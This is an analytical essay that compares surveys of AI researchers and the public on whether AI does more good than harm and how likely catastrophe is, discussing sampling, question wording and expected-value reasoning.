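# Do AI Researchers Believe Their Work Is Good for the World?

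## Whose beliefs are measured, and what "good for the world" can mean

For more than a decade, researchers have surveyed artificial intelligence (AI) practitioners about when machines will match human abilities and whether that will do good or harm. Practitioners are people whose job is to research, design or build AI systems, at a university or a company. Governments and newspapers cite their answers because practitioners know the technology firsthand and have some influence over its future.

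Researchers' answers can look contradictory. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. About 87% agreed that the field would have a positive effect on the world in future, and 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war this century. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) similarly found that about half of the respondents who leaned optimistic about very advanced AI still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

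Much of the contradiction goes away once one looks at what each question was about.

### Four things to judge, and three ways to judge them

Someone who calls AI good for the world may mean the model, dataset or product they work on. They may mean everything published in their field, such as NLP or computer vision. They may also mean AI as people use it today, including chatbots and deepfakes, or future AI that outperforms people.

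Surveys mostly concern the last three. Michael and colleagues asked about a field, using the statement "On net, NLP research has had a positive impact on the world." Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked practitioners in 2025 how they saw AI's current effect on society and, separately, its effect over roughly the next ten years. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

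Other questions cover more than one of these categories. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, judged AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, which is long enough to include both today's products and whatever replaces them. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked about the balance of risks and benefits of AI in general. They warn that researchers mean different things by "AI", so two people who gave the same answer may have had quite different systems in mind.

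People can also make different kinds of judgement. They can judge intentions, meaning whether they or their colleagues are trying to do something worthwhile. They can judge net effect, meaning whether the good something does outweighs the harm. Or they can estimate catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. We can infer very little about net effect or catastrophic risk from good intentions.

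One person's answers can vary widely with the question. Imagine an engineer, Ines, who builds software that turns the slurred speech of stroke patients into clear text. She means well, thinks the software does far more good than harm, and can't see how it would end civilisation. She is more hesitant in saying that her field, speech recognition, is good for the world. It gave deaf people live captions, but it also made it cheap to transcribe other people's phone calls in bulk. She is negative about AI as people use it today, because her father lost his savings to a caller with a cloned voice and she thinks such frauds outweigh the conveniences. For AI that outperforms people, she estimates a 65% chance of a good outcome, 20% of a neutral one, 10% of a bad one and 5% of extinction.

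Ines has not contradicted herself anywhere. Yet a surveyor could record her as an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which question came up.

Her last answer contains a further wrinkle. Grace and colleagues counted people as net optimists if they found good outcomes likelier than bad ones. Ines qualifies easily, at 65% to 15%. But that comparison leaves out how good or how bad the outcomes would be. Give a good outcome the value +1, a neutral one 0, a bad one −1, and extinction −*V*. The average value she should expect is then

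0.65 − 0.10 − 0.05*V*

which drops below zero as soon as *V* is larger than 11. If Ines thinks extinction is more than eleven times as bad as an ordinary good outcome is good, she is an optimist in the survey and still ought to regard the whole venture as a bad bet. (A decent chance of an extremely good outcome would pull the sum back up; I have given her none, to keep the arithmetic short.) So "good outcomes are more likely" and "building this is good for the world" are different claims, and a person can accept the first while rejecting the second.

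Some pessimistic practitioners may also stay in AI because they view their own project more favorably than the field as a whole. Loakman and Lin found that about half of the practitioners they surveyed took a negative view of AI's long-term effect on society, and they suggest that such people may stay to steer the technology in a better direction. This is a guess, because they didn't ask practitioners why they stay.

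### Who answers

Nobody keeps a register of AI practitioners, so survey researchers start from whatever list they can get. The easiest to get is a list of people who have published papers.

One population is researchers who publish at the few large annual conferences where much of the best AI work appears. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Grace and colleagues run through the organisation AI Impacts, goes to people who have recently published at such venues; the 2023 round drew 2,778 respondents from five conferences and a journal. Michael and colleagues similarly surveyed NLP researchers with at least two papers at the field's conferences in three years. Of the 327 who qualified and responded, 73% were in academia and 22% in industry.

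O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a broader group in the summer of 2024. They took names from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, partly because people outside universities use it too, but 77% of the respondents still worked in universities or research organisations. The sample included people who design the algorithms, scientists from other disciplines who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI.

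Both methods miss developers who ship products but never write papers. Evidence about them has to come from surveys of technology workers, which tend to be older or smaller. Miller and Coldicutt (2019), in *People, Power and Technology*, surveyed 1,010 people in technology jobs in the United Kingdom, only some of whom worked on AI.

Surveys rarely reach many staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk using the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers in several rounds. Of the 227 whose type of employer is known, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. Nine people are too few to give a reliable percentage for lab staff, and because the organisers were looking for risk specialists, the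 count doesn't indicate the size of the labs' workforce.

This imbalance matters a lot on some questions. In the 2022 NLP survey, 82% of academics agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. Those industry respondents were an unusual group, since 62% of them described their jobs as oriented towards publication. On other questions, the employer makes little difference. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanted AI companies to train only on material whose creators had given explicit permission.

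We can't know in advance which sort of question "is your work good for the world?" would be. A frontier-lab engineer may see systems that the public has not seen, and may own shares in the company that makes them. These two facts could influence the engineer's answer in opposite directions. The opinions of a professor, a frontier-lab engineer and someone who fits a bought-in model into a hospital's booking system can't be taken to represent one another.

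### How to read the numbers

The 2023 ESPAI survey had a response rate, the share of invited people who answer, of 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the share of people who started their questionnaire (7,595 of the 99,516 who received an invitation). 5.3% of those invited (5,318) finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people. Loakman and Lin have no response rate because they recruited through mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and the number of people who saw the link is unknown. Their sample was 76 practitioners after they removed those who rated their own knowledge of AI too low.

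A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who answer think differently from the people who don't. Survey researchers call this error nonresponse bias, and it could arise if people decline because they object to the questions. In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He read the questions and declined, objecting that many of them took the perspective of people who already fear an AI apocalypse, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

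Simple arithmetic shows how much nonresponse could distort a survey's result. Suppose 15% of a group respond and 68% of those are net optimists, as in ESPAI. Those optimists make up about 10% of everyone invited. The true share of optimists would be 10% if all the nonrespondents were pessimists and 95% if they were all optimists. It is very unlikely to be near either extreme. But a survey of thousands can be as misleading as a survey of hundreds, because a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow this range.

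Evidence about who didn't respond can narrow this uncertainty. Grace and colleagues paid respondents, gave few hints of the subject in the invitation, and found similar response rates across most groups of researchers they compared. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI. That counts against the idea that the survey mainly attracted people committed to a cause, though it can't rule out subtler differences between those who responded and those who didn't.

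Many of the figures come from surveys that ask respondents how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement. Michael and colleagues offered a four-point scale with no neutral middle, and told respondents to choose "weakly agree" even if they leaned only slightly toward agreement. Respondents could also say that a question was ill-posed or that they knew too little to answer, but the published percentages leave those answers out. So "87% agree" means 87% of those who took a side, including some who barely leaned toward agreement.

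Many people choose a middle option when surveys offer one. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Tech Brew (2025) breaks this down into 54% who saw more benefits and 33% who called the two roughly equal. The identical 87% in the two surveys is a coincidence, and the figures describe rather different views.

In semi-structured interviews, the interviewer asks every participant about the same list of topics and is free to follow up on whatever comes up. Unlike checkbox questions, these interviews can show how a person gets from "my work helps patients" to "the field worries me". The samples are small, often a few dozen people, so they cannot show how common a belief is.

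### The question that surveyors rarely ask

None of the surveys above asked AI practitioners outright whether their own work is good for the world, and no other large published survey appears to have done so, though a few surveys come close.

In 2018 Blind, an app where technology employees talk anonymously, asked its users, "Is your company making the world a better place?" Dice's *Which Tech Employers are Making the World a Better Place?* (2018) reported that about two thirds of 10,589 respondents said yes. The share ranged from 91% at Tesla to 27% at Oracle, and Dice suspected that job satisfaction explained a good part of the difference. Futurism pointed out that nobody knew who the respondents were. When Facebook asked its own staff a similar question, half said the company made the world better, Varnham O'Regan and Toonkel reported in *Does Facebook Make the World Better?* around the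 time the company renamed itself Meta in 2021. Both polls included salespeople and lawyers as well as engineers, and both asked about the employer, which an engineer can be ashamed of while being proud of its product.

A survey of 160 American AI professionals focused more closely on individual projects. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asked them about working on AI projects funded by the US Defense Department. CSET's *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine* reports that the ability to do good was among their most compelling reasons for taking on such a project, alongside interesting research. This shows that doing good is a motive when practitioners choose work, but it doesn't measure whether they believe their current work does any good.

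The closest approach is probably the 2019 British survey in which Miller and Coldicutt asked technology workers whether they had ever been in a situation at work where someone made a decision about a technology that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society. Among those working in AI, 59% said yes, against 28% of all technology workers. In the same survey, 81% of all technology workers said that technology had, on balance, been good for society. The report's summary describes the 59% as people with experience of working on products they felt might be harmful, which goes further than the question did. The decision may have concerned a colleague's product, or the marketing of a product that was otherwise fine, and someone who has seen one bad decision can still think their own work does more good than harm.

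## Surveys on whether AI does more good than harm

Most researchers judge the effect of their field, or of AI in general, to be positive. In surveys from 2022 and 2024, only about 9% to 15% thought the harm or the risk was greater. In a much smaller 2025 survey, about half took a negative view. The difference could reflect a real change in opinion or an unusual sample.

### Two surveys from the spring of 2022

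The usual baseline is a survey that Michael and colleagues ran in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the NLP researchers surveyed, 89% agreed that the field's net effect on the world had been positive so far, and 87% agreed that it would be positive in future.

In the same survey, 67% agreed that most of the research coming out in NLP was of dubious scientific value. This is compatible with believing that NLP does more good than harm if a few lines of work, such as machine translation, do enough good to make up for many forgettable papers.

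Thirty-six percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, but the statement drew a lot of criticism. A person who puts the chance at only 2% might still call it plausible and agree. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed if the statement had described something milder than nuclear war. Others objected that AI doesn't make decisions, because people choose the data and deploy the system. The 36% therefore can't be turned into a probability of disaster.

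23% of respondents held both views, expecting NLP to do good on balance and finding a catastrophe plausible. The two beliefs do pull against each other. Among those who expected a positive future effect, 32% thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who didn't. (32% of 87% is 28%, so the 23% is probably a share of all 327 respondents, including those who declined to take a side on one of the statements.)

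That is about 75 people. Michael and colleagues suggest that these respondents may expect benefits large enough to outweigh even a threat to civilisation. A more mundane explanation is that the first statement was about NLP and the second was about AI and machine learning as a whole, so a translation researcher could approve of translation work and still worry about what other people are building.

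59% of respondents agreed that it is unethical to build and release a system that people can easily use for harm. Women were much more likely to agree than men (74% to 53%). The word "easily" is open to interpretation. On a strict reading, it would be unethical to release most general-purpose language models, since anyone can ask one for spam, and it seems unlikely that all 59% meant that. But most respondents evidently thought that a developer's responsibility extends to what users do.

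The 327 respondents were about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. Of these respondents, 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional society. The survey didn't include the public, so it has no outside group to compare the respondents with.

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) put different questions to a larger group a few weeks earlier, in March and April 2022. Bao, a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, emailed 29,655 people at American institutions who had published AI-related papers, and 2,352 of them (8%) completed most of the questionnaire. About half of the respondents worked in computer and information science. Many of the others were engineers, doctors or biologists, some of whom probably used AI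 more than they built it.

Bao asked respondents how likely AI was to cause various good and bad outcomes, then used a statistical procedure to group people with similar patterns of answers. Because the good and bad outcomes were separate items, someone could rate both as likely, which a single question about net effect does not allow.

Bao, Calice and Brossard published the analysis as a journal article in 2025, and O'Donovan and colleagues quote these results from it:

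| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The scientists almost certainly answered in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the article's publication date is misleading. The article has the same number of respondents and the same response rate as the dissertation, and nearly the same title as one of its chapters.

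Ambivalent respondents, in this sense, have strong opinions about both risks and benefits, and see both as high. They differ from people with no opinion and from the "ambiguous" group, who presumably had no clear leaning on either. Ambivalence was the most common position among the scientists, and about twice as common among them as among the public. But someone who sees high risks and high benefits could still think that AI does more good than harm, or the reverse.

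The ambivalent group may help to explain the high agreement rates in the NLP survey. That survey had no middle option, so a slight leaning towards agreement counted as agreement. If Bao's positive, ambivalent and ambiguous scientists had all leaned towards "positive" in a survey like that, 90% would have agreed, which is close to the NLP survey's 87% and 89%. This comparison is only suggestive because the two populations differ, but an agreement rate of nearly 90% is compatible with a field in which only one person in five is plainly enthusiastic.

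### Benefits against risks in 2024

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London collected 4,260 survey responses between 20 June and 22 July 2024 and published their paper in March 2026. Of the respondents, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or match its risks, and 9% said the risks were greater.

In the largest of these surveys, though, 33% of the researchers thought the good and harm were about equal, so 54% clearly thought AI was good for the world.

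Splitting the figure also widens the gap between researchers and the public. O'Donovan and colleagues compare their results with a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, in which 57% of the public said that benefits outweigh or balance risks and 28% said that risks outweigh benefits. The share of researchers who said that benefits outweigh or balance risks was 30 points higher. But *AI's Promise and Peril*, a Santa Cruz Works summary of an article in *Nature*, reports that only 13% of the British public saw more benefits than risks. The researchers' figure was 54%, a gap of 41 points. About 44% of the public therefore thought that benefits and risks balance, which was the most common view.

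Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 29% of the researchers favoured developing AI as quickly as possible and about 40% opposed it. Since 54% saw more benefits than risks, at least a quarter of all the respondents must have thought AI beneficial on balance without supporting that pace.

A second survey, conducted by the Pew Research Center between August and October 2024, gave a very similar result (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Pew, a polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for, or spoken at, at least one of 21 AI conferences. Some of those conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so the "experts" include people who study or manage AI as well as people who build it.

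Fifty-six percent of them expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the country over the next two decades. Reed, a journalist who covered the results, gives the negative share as 15%. The other options were "equally positive and negative" and "not sure". Among 5,410 American adults whom Pew recruited by random sampling, 17% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one.

The experts were more optimistic about themselves than about the country. 76% thought more use of AI would benefit them personally, and 15% thought it would harm them. The personal question had no "equally" option, which may explain part of the gap between this 76% and the 56% who were optimistic about the country. But the result isn't surprising, since most of the experts make their living from AI.

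An overall answer also doesn't show how much experts' expectations differ between areas of life. 73% of the experts expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, but only about one in ten expected a good effect on elections. Two experts could agree on both and still give different overall answers because they care about different things.

The gap between men and women was wider among the experts than among the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive impact on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. If half the experts had been women, the same rates would have put the overall figure just under 50%. Men made up 81% of the UCL sample and 79% of Bao's. AI research is mostly male, so these samples may represent the field fairly well, but some of the field's optimism reflects its gender makeup.

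Optimism about AI didn't always extend to the companies that sell it. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

### What worries researchers most, and whom they hold responsible

A question about AI's net effect can't show which harms people considered. O'Donovan and colleagues therefore also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading the answers and sorting them by hand. The team ended up with 51 categories and could assign each answer to as many as three.

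The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk, the risk that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, accounted for 3.4%. In slightly fewer than one in 70 answers, respondents said that nothing about AI was worrying.

The team present the 3.4% as a corrective to public debate, which they think pays too much attention to human extinction. The figure shows that extinction isn't the first worry of most AI researchers, but more than 3.4% may take the possibility seriously. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily name misinformation as the top worry, because misinformation is already happening. In the NLP survey, which asked directly about a catastrophe, the share who agreed was about ten times as large.

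The figure for existential risk also depends on how the team drew the categories. They separately counted "alignment and control", the problem of keeping AI in line with human interests, at 4.0%, fears about superintelligent or sentient systems at 2.0%, and the loss of human agency at 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these make up about a tenth of the answers, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one category. Karanam similarly warns that the 3% figure is incomplete.

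Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI systems after they leave the laboratory. O'Donovan and colleagues see in this some sign of a division of moral labour, the view that researchers are responsible for the research and others for its uses. A person who holds this view can worry a great deal about AI without doubting their own work.

But two thirds of respondents to the same survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' real-world effects, which is hard to reconcile with that reading. The result surprised the survey team, who had expected researchers to pass the responsibility to users.

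The two results can be reconciled in a couple of ways. People can worry about misuse and still blame the developer for it, just as someone can fear drunk drivers and still think carmakers should fit better brakes. It is also unclear whom respondents had in mind as "the people who create AI systems". A theorist who proves results about learning algorithms may have been thinking of OpenAI rather than themselves. In the free-text answers, one person who worried about malicious use listed "profit-hungry corporations" among the culprits, so the bad users may include companies that employ AI researchers.

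The public also seems to view responsibility differently. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the longer report on the survey, reports that the two groups disagree about who is responsible for keeping the use of AI safe.

### Researchers and the public

Researchers are more positive about AI than the public, though they are mostly no less worried about it. Bao found that AI scientists and the public rated the risks about equally high, but the scientists rated the benefits higher.

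The UCL survey had similar results. Researchers and the British public both chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three harms. According to Santa Cruz Works, 77% of researchers and 68% of the public picked disinformation, while 65% of researchers and 71% of the public picked data use. The two groups differed far more on benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

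In the American survey, McClain and colleagues found that experts shared some of the public's concerns but were much less worried about others. Among the experts, 70% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, as were 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. But only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public, and 37% were highly concerned about the loss of human connection, compared with 57% of the public. The gap was largest on job losses, which AI experts probably have less reason to fear than most people.

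Researchers may see more benefits because they know more about what the technology can do. They may also benefit more from it themselves. Among the American experts, 76% expected to gain personally from AI, compared with 24% of the public. These surveys can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The British comparison is also rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered in 2024, while the members of the public all lived in the United Kingdom and answered in 2023, when AI tools were weaker and fewer people had used them.

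### A gloomier result in 2025

Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 practitioners in 2025. Of these, 46% took a negative view of AI's current impact on society, and 51% of its impact over the next ten years or so. 33% were favourable about the long term. Given a list of areas that included healthcare, research and education, 21% could not name one in which AI did more good than harm.

The 212 members of the public in the same survey were even more negative, with 83% negative about the present and 77% about the future. Like the other surveys, Loakman and Lin's found that practitioners are more positive than the public. But 51% of its practitioners were negative, compared with 9% in the UCL survey and 15% in the American one.

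Chance alone does not explain the difference from 15%. If the 76 people were a random sample, the 51% result (39 people) would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 62%. For the question about the present, the range would be 35% to 57%. Both ranges are far above 15%.

The middle option explains some of the differences between surveys, though not this one. One way to see this is to leave out everyone who gave a neutral or "equal" answer and look only at those who took a side:

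| Survey and subject | When people answered | Positive | Negative | Positive, of those who took a side | Same figure for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: future effect of NLP | May–June 2022 | 87% | 13% | 87% | not asked |
| O'Donovan and colleagues: AI's benefits against its risks | June–July 2024 | 54% | 9% | 86% | 32% |
| McClain and colleagues: AI's effect on the US over 20 years | August–October 2024 | 56% | 15% | 79% | 33% |
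| Loakman and Lin: AI's effect on society over about ten years | 2025 | 33% | 51% | 39% | 11% |

On this measure, the first three surveys nearly agree. The apparent drop from 87% in 2022 to 54% in 2024 disappears, and seems to come mostly from offering respondents a middle option. This assumes that people who chose the middle would otherwise have split in the same proportions as everyone else, which nobody has tested. The 2025 survey is still more negative than the others. Even if every UCL respondent who called risks and benefits equal had leaned negative, the negative share would have been 42%, below the 2025 survey's 46%.

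The wording of the scale may have contributed. Loakman and Lin labelled only the two ends of their five-point scale, so a respondent who marked 2 counts as negative even though that point had no label. Their long-term question is also ambiguous, because it asked how people perceived AI's impact "to change long-term". Someone who thinks AI is very good for society now and expects it to be slightly less good in ten years could reasonably have given a low score.

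The average scores are weak evidence that the 51% who answered negatively about the long term shouldn't be taken too literally. The long-term average was 2.57 out of 5, slightly higher than the 2.54 for the present, even though more people answered negatively about the long term. On average, practitioners expected about the same effect in ten years as now. But the question about the present was clearly worded, and 46% still answered it negatively.

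Region is easier to reject as an explanation. Most of the 2025 respondents were in Europe, where people might be warier of AI than in the United States. But about 40% of the UCL respondents worked in the European Union or the United Kingdom. Even if all of the 9% who thought the risks greater were in that group, only about 22% of the Europeans would have held that view. O'Donovan and colleagues also found no substantial difference between researchers in the UK and the rest on any major issue.

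The way the survey recruited respondents may have affected its results. Loakman and Lin found practitioners through mailing lists, social media posts and industry contacts, and members of the public through Reddit and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in each other's questionnaires. Anyone could pass the link on. People who are angry about AI have more reason to open such a link and to share it with friends who feel the same way.

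The public's answers provide a check on this. In Pew's random sample of Americans, 35% were negative about the next 20 years, while 77% of the public in the 2025 survey were negative about the long term, a difference of 42 points. The difference between Pew's experts and the 2025 practitioners is 36 points. Since the two differences are similar, whatever made the answers more negative was probably not specific to people who build AI.

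Recruitment seems to be the largest reason for the difference between the surveys, with wording a smaller one. A general decline in opinion of AI during 2025 could also have contributed, but a later survey of the public found a much narrower split than 77% against 10%. When King's College London surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 people in the UK in April 2026, 39% disagreed that AI is positive for humanity and 24% agreed.

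At least 39 people who were working on AI when they answered this survey expected its long-term effect on society to be negative. The survey is not good evidence that half of AI practitioners think AI is bad for society.

### Has opinion worsened since 2022?

These surveys can't show whether researchers' views changed over time, because each asked a different question of a different population, and the subject changed from NLP research to AI as a whole. The share of positive answers was 87% in 2022, 54% and 56% in 2024, and 33% in 2025, but the same researcher could have answered the questions differently without a change of mind.

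The two surveys from 2022 show how much results can depend on method alone. Within a few months of each other, one team found that 87% of researchers expected their field to do good, and another classed 20.6% of AI scientists as "positive". That difference is larger than the supposed fall over the following three years.

The share of negative answers looks much steadier than the share of positive ones, at least up to 2024. In 2022, 13% of NLP researchers disagreed that the field's future effect would be positive, and 9.5% of the AI scientists in the other survey that year were sceptical. In 2024, the figures were 9% and 15%. They are no more comparable than the positive ones, but there is no sign in them that ChatGPT turned many researchers against AI.

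There is little evidence from the period since then. The UCL survey closed before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and AI has become far more capable since. In June 2026 *Nature* published a poll of 1,907 scientists, almost 48% of whom felt negative about AI and about 30% positive, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*. Those figures are very close to Loakman and Lin's for practitioners, but the poll covered scientists in general, most of whom don't build AI, and their complaints may be about how chatbots are affecting their own disciplines.

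Practitioners may therefore have changed their minds in 2025 or 2026, but nobody has shown that they did. ESPAI repeats its questions from one round to the next, but they concern machines that outperform people at everything, so the answers can't show whether researchers have changed their minds about current AI. The cleanest test would be to ask the 2024 UCL question of a new sample of authors drawn in the same way, and to report the "roughly equal" answers separately.

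## Surveys on catastrophic risk, and how optimism and fear coexist

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 68% of AI researchers thought that machines able to outperform people at everything were more likely to be good for humanity than bad. Yet 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Many people gave both answers, and the two are consistent. It is much less clear how seriously to take their estimates of the chance of such an outcome.

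### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

ESPAI defines "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that outperform human workers at every task, except those where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The definition concerns what is feasible, whether or not anyone deploys it. Respondents assumed that such machines will exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: "extremely good" (such as a rapid rise in flourishing), a milder good outcome, a roughly neutral one, a milder bad one, and "extremely bad" (such as human extinction).

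Someone who thinks AI will probably be wonderful but might kill everyone can put 60% on the best outcome and 10% on the worst. In the UCL survey, the same person would have had to choose between "more benefits" and "roughly equal".

Respondents did not have to say whether anyone should build such machines, or whether their own research brings them closer.

### Three waves, and a fourth that has not appeared

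Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, reported the answers of 355 machine learning researchers to the first wave of the survey, in 2016, and noted that nearly four times as many had not answered. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with almost the same questions, and 738 authors from two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, took part. The 2023 wave added four venues and drew 2,778 respondents. Its results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

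| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | not given | 14% | 9% |
| Share of people who gave "extremely bad" 10% or more | not given | 48% | 38% |
| Share of people who gave "extremely bad" 50% or more | 3% | 9% | not given |

The median is the middle answer when respondents are ranked from least to most worried. A median of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction, a misreading Grace (2023) warned against in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

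The median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout. But between 2016 and 2022, the median chance of an extremely good outcome halved, and the share of people who thought disaster at least as likely as not tripled. In 2022, respondents on average put 50% on the two good outcomes and 31% on the two bad ones.

A year later, respondents' average estimate of the chance of disaster had fallen from 14% to 9%. This is odd, because they also expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner. In 2022 they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2060, and in 2023 by 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so perhaps using a helpful chatbot reassured people.

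The fall is too large to be chance, and the new venues don't explain it, since Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else. But people quitting the survey early might explain it. In 2022, only 559 of the 738 respondents answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If everyone who quit in 2022 would have given disaster a less than 10% chance, the share who gave it 10% or more would have been 36%, slightly below the 2023 figure, instead of 48%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that early quitting could account for the entire apparent change.

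A 2019 survey outside the ESPAI series found a median lower than 5%. Grace and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues offered 524 researchers the same five outcomes and got a median of 2% for the worst one. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang's team had reworded many of the ESPAI questions, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. AlexChalk (2025) asked online for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the results should be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described them as "coming soon" that October. The latest published ESPAI figures therefore date from October 2023, before the first reasoning models.

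### How many optimists also fear disaster

In the 2023 survey, 48% of net optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Net optimists made up 68% of the sample, so about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 = 33%) expected more good than bad but still saw at least a 5% chance of disaster. In the 2022 NLP survey, 23% of respondents held roughly the same two views.

Likewise, 59% of net pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome. Altogether, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Most of the disagreement in the field also exists as uncertainty within individual researchers, so the field evidently isn't split into one camp that expects paradise and another that expects ruin.

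AI Impacts also gave each person one of three more direct questions. The 38% to 51% range in the paper's summary comes from these and the five-outcome question together:

| What respondents estimated | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
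| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The third row looks wrong because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. No individual made this mistake, because each person saw only one of the three direct questions. The difference between 47% and 51% is also small enough to be chance. It has a large effect on the median only because people tend to answer in round numbers. If many people answer 5% and many answer 10%, a few more answers of 10% can double the median. The gap between the "5%" and "10%" that some reports quote as different findings is therefore mostly a product of chance and round numbers.

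### Why an optimist can still think it's a bad bet

A researcher might divide the 100% as follows. The numbers are illustrative, the values are on an arbitrary scale, and *V* is how bad the worst outcome is.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 30% | +10 | 3.0 |
| On balance good | 35% | +2 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 10% | −2 | −0.2 |
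| Extremely bad | 5% | −*V* | −0.05*V* |

The expected value, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

3.0 + 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.05*V* = 3.5 − 0.05*V*

The researcher is a clear net optimist, assigning a 65% probability to good outcomes and 15% to bad ones. But the expected value falls to zero at *V* = 70, and it is negative if extinction is more than seven times as bad as the extremely good outcome is good.

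Ines, the speech engineer, had the same 65% and 5%, yet her sum turned negative at only 11 because she gave no chance to an extremely good outcome. So two people can agree on the chance of extinction and the chance that things go well, but disagree about whether the gamble is a good one, because one expects much more from success.

There is no agreed value for *V*. If extinction is as bad as great flourishing is good, then *V* is 10 and the expected value is +3. Someone who counts all the future generations lost might set *V* at 1,000, which gives −46.5. But that person should probably also raise the value of the extremely good outcome, since flourishing could last for many generations too. The sum is just as sensitive to the probability. Moving five percentage points from "neutral" to "extremely bad" lowers the break-even value of *V* from 70 to 35.

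Work with a positive expected value may still be better delayed. Suppose *V* is 40, so that going ahead now is worth 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, and that ten more years of preparation would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 2%, with the other three points going to "neutral". Waiting is then worth 3.5 − 0.8 = 2.7, minus whatever people lose by getting the benefits ten years later. If that loss is smaller than 1.2, the researcher should want to wait, despite being an optimist about AI.

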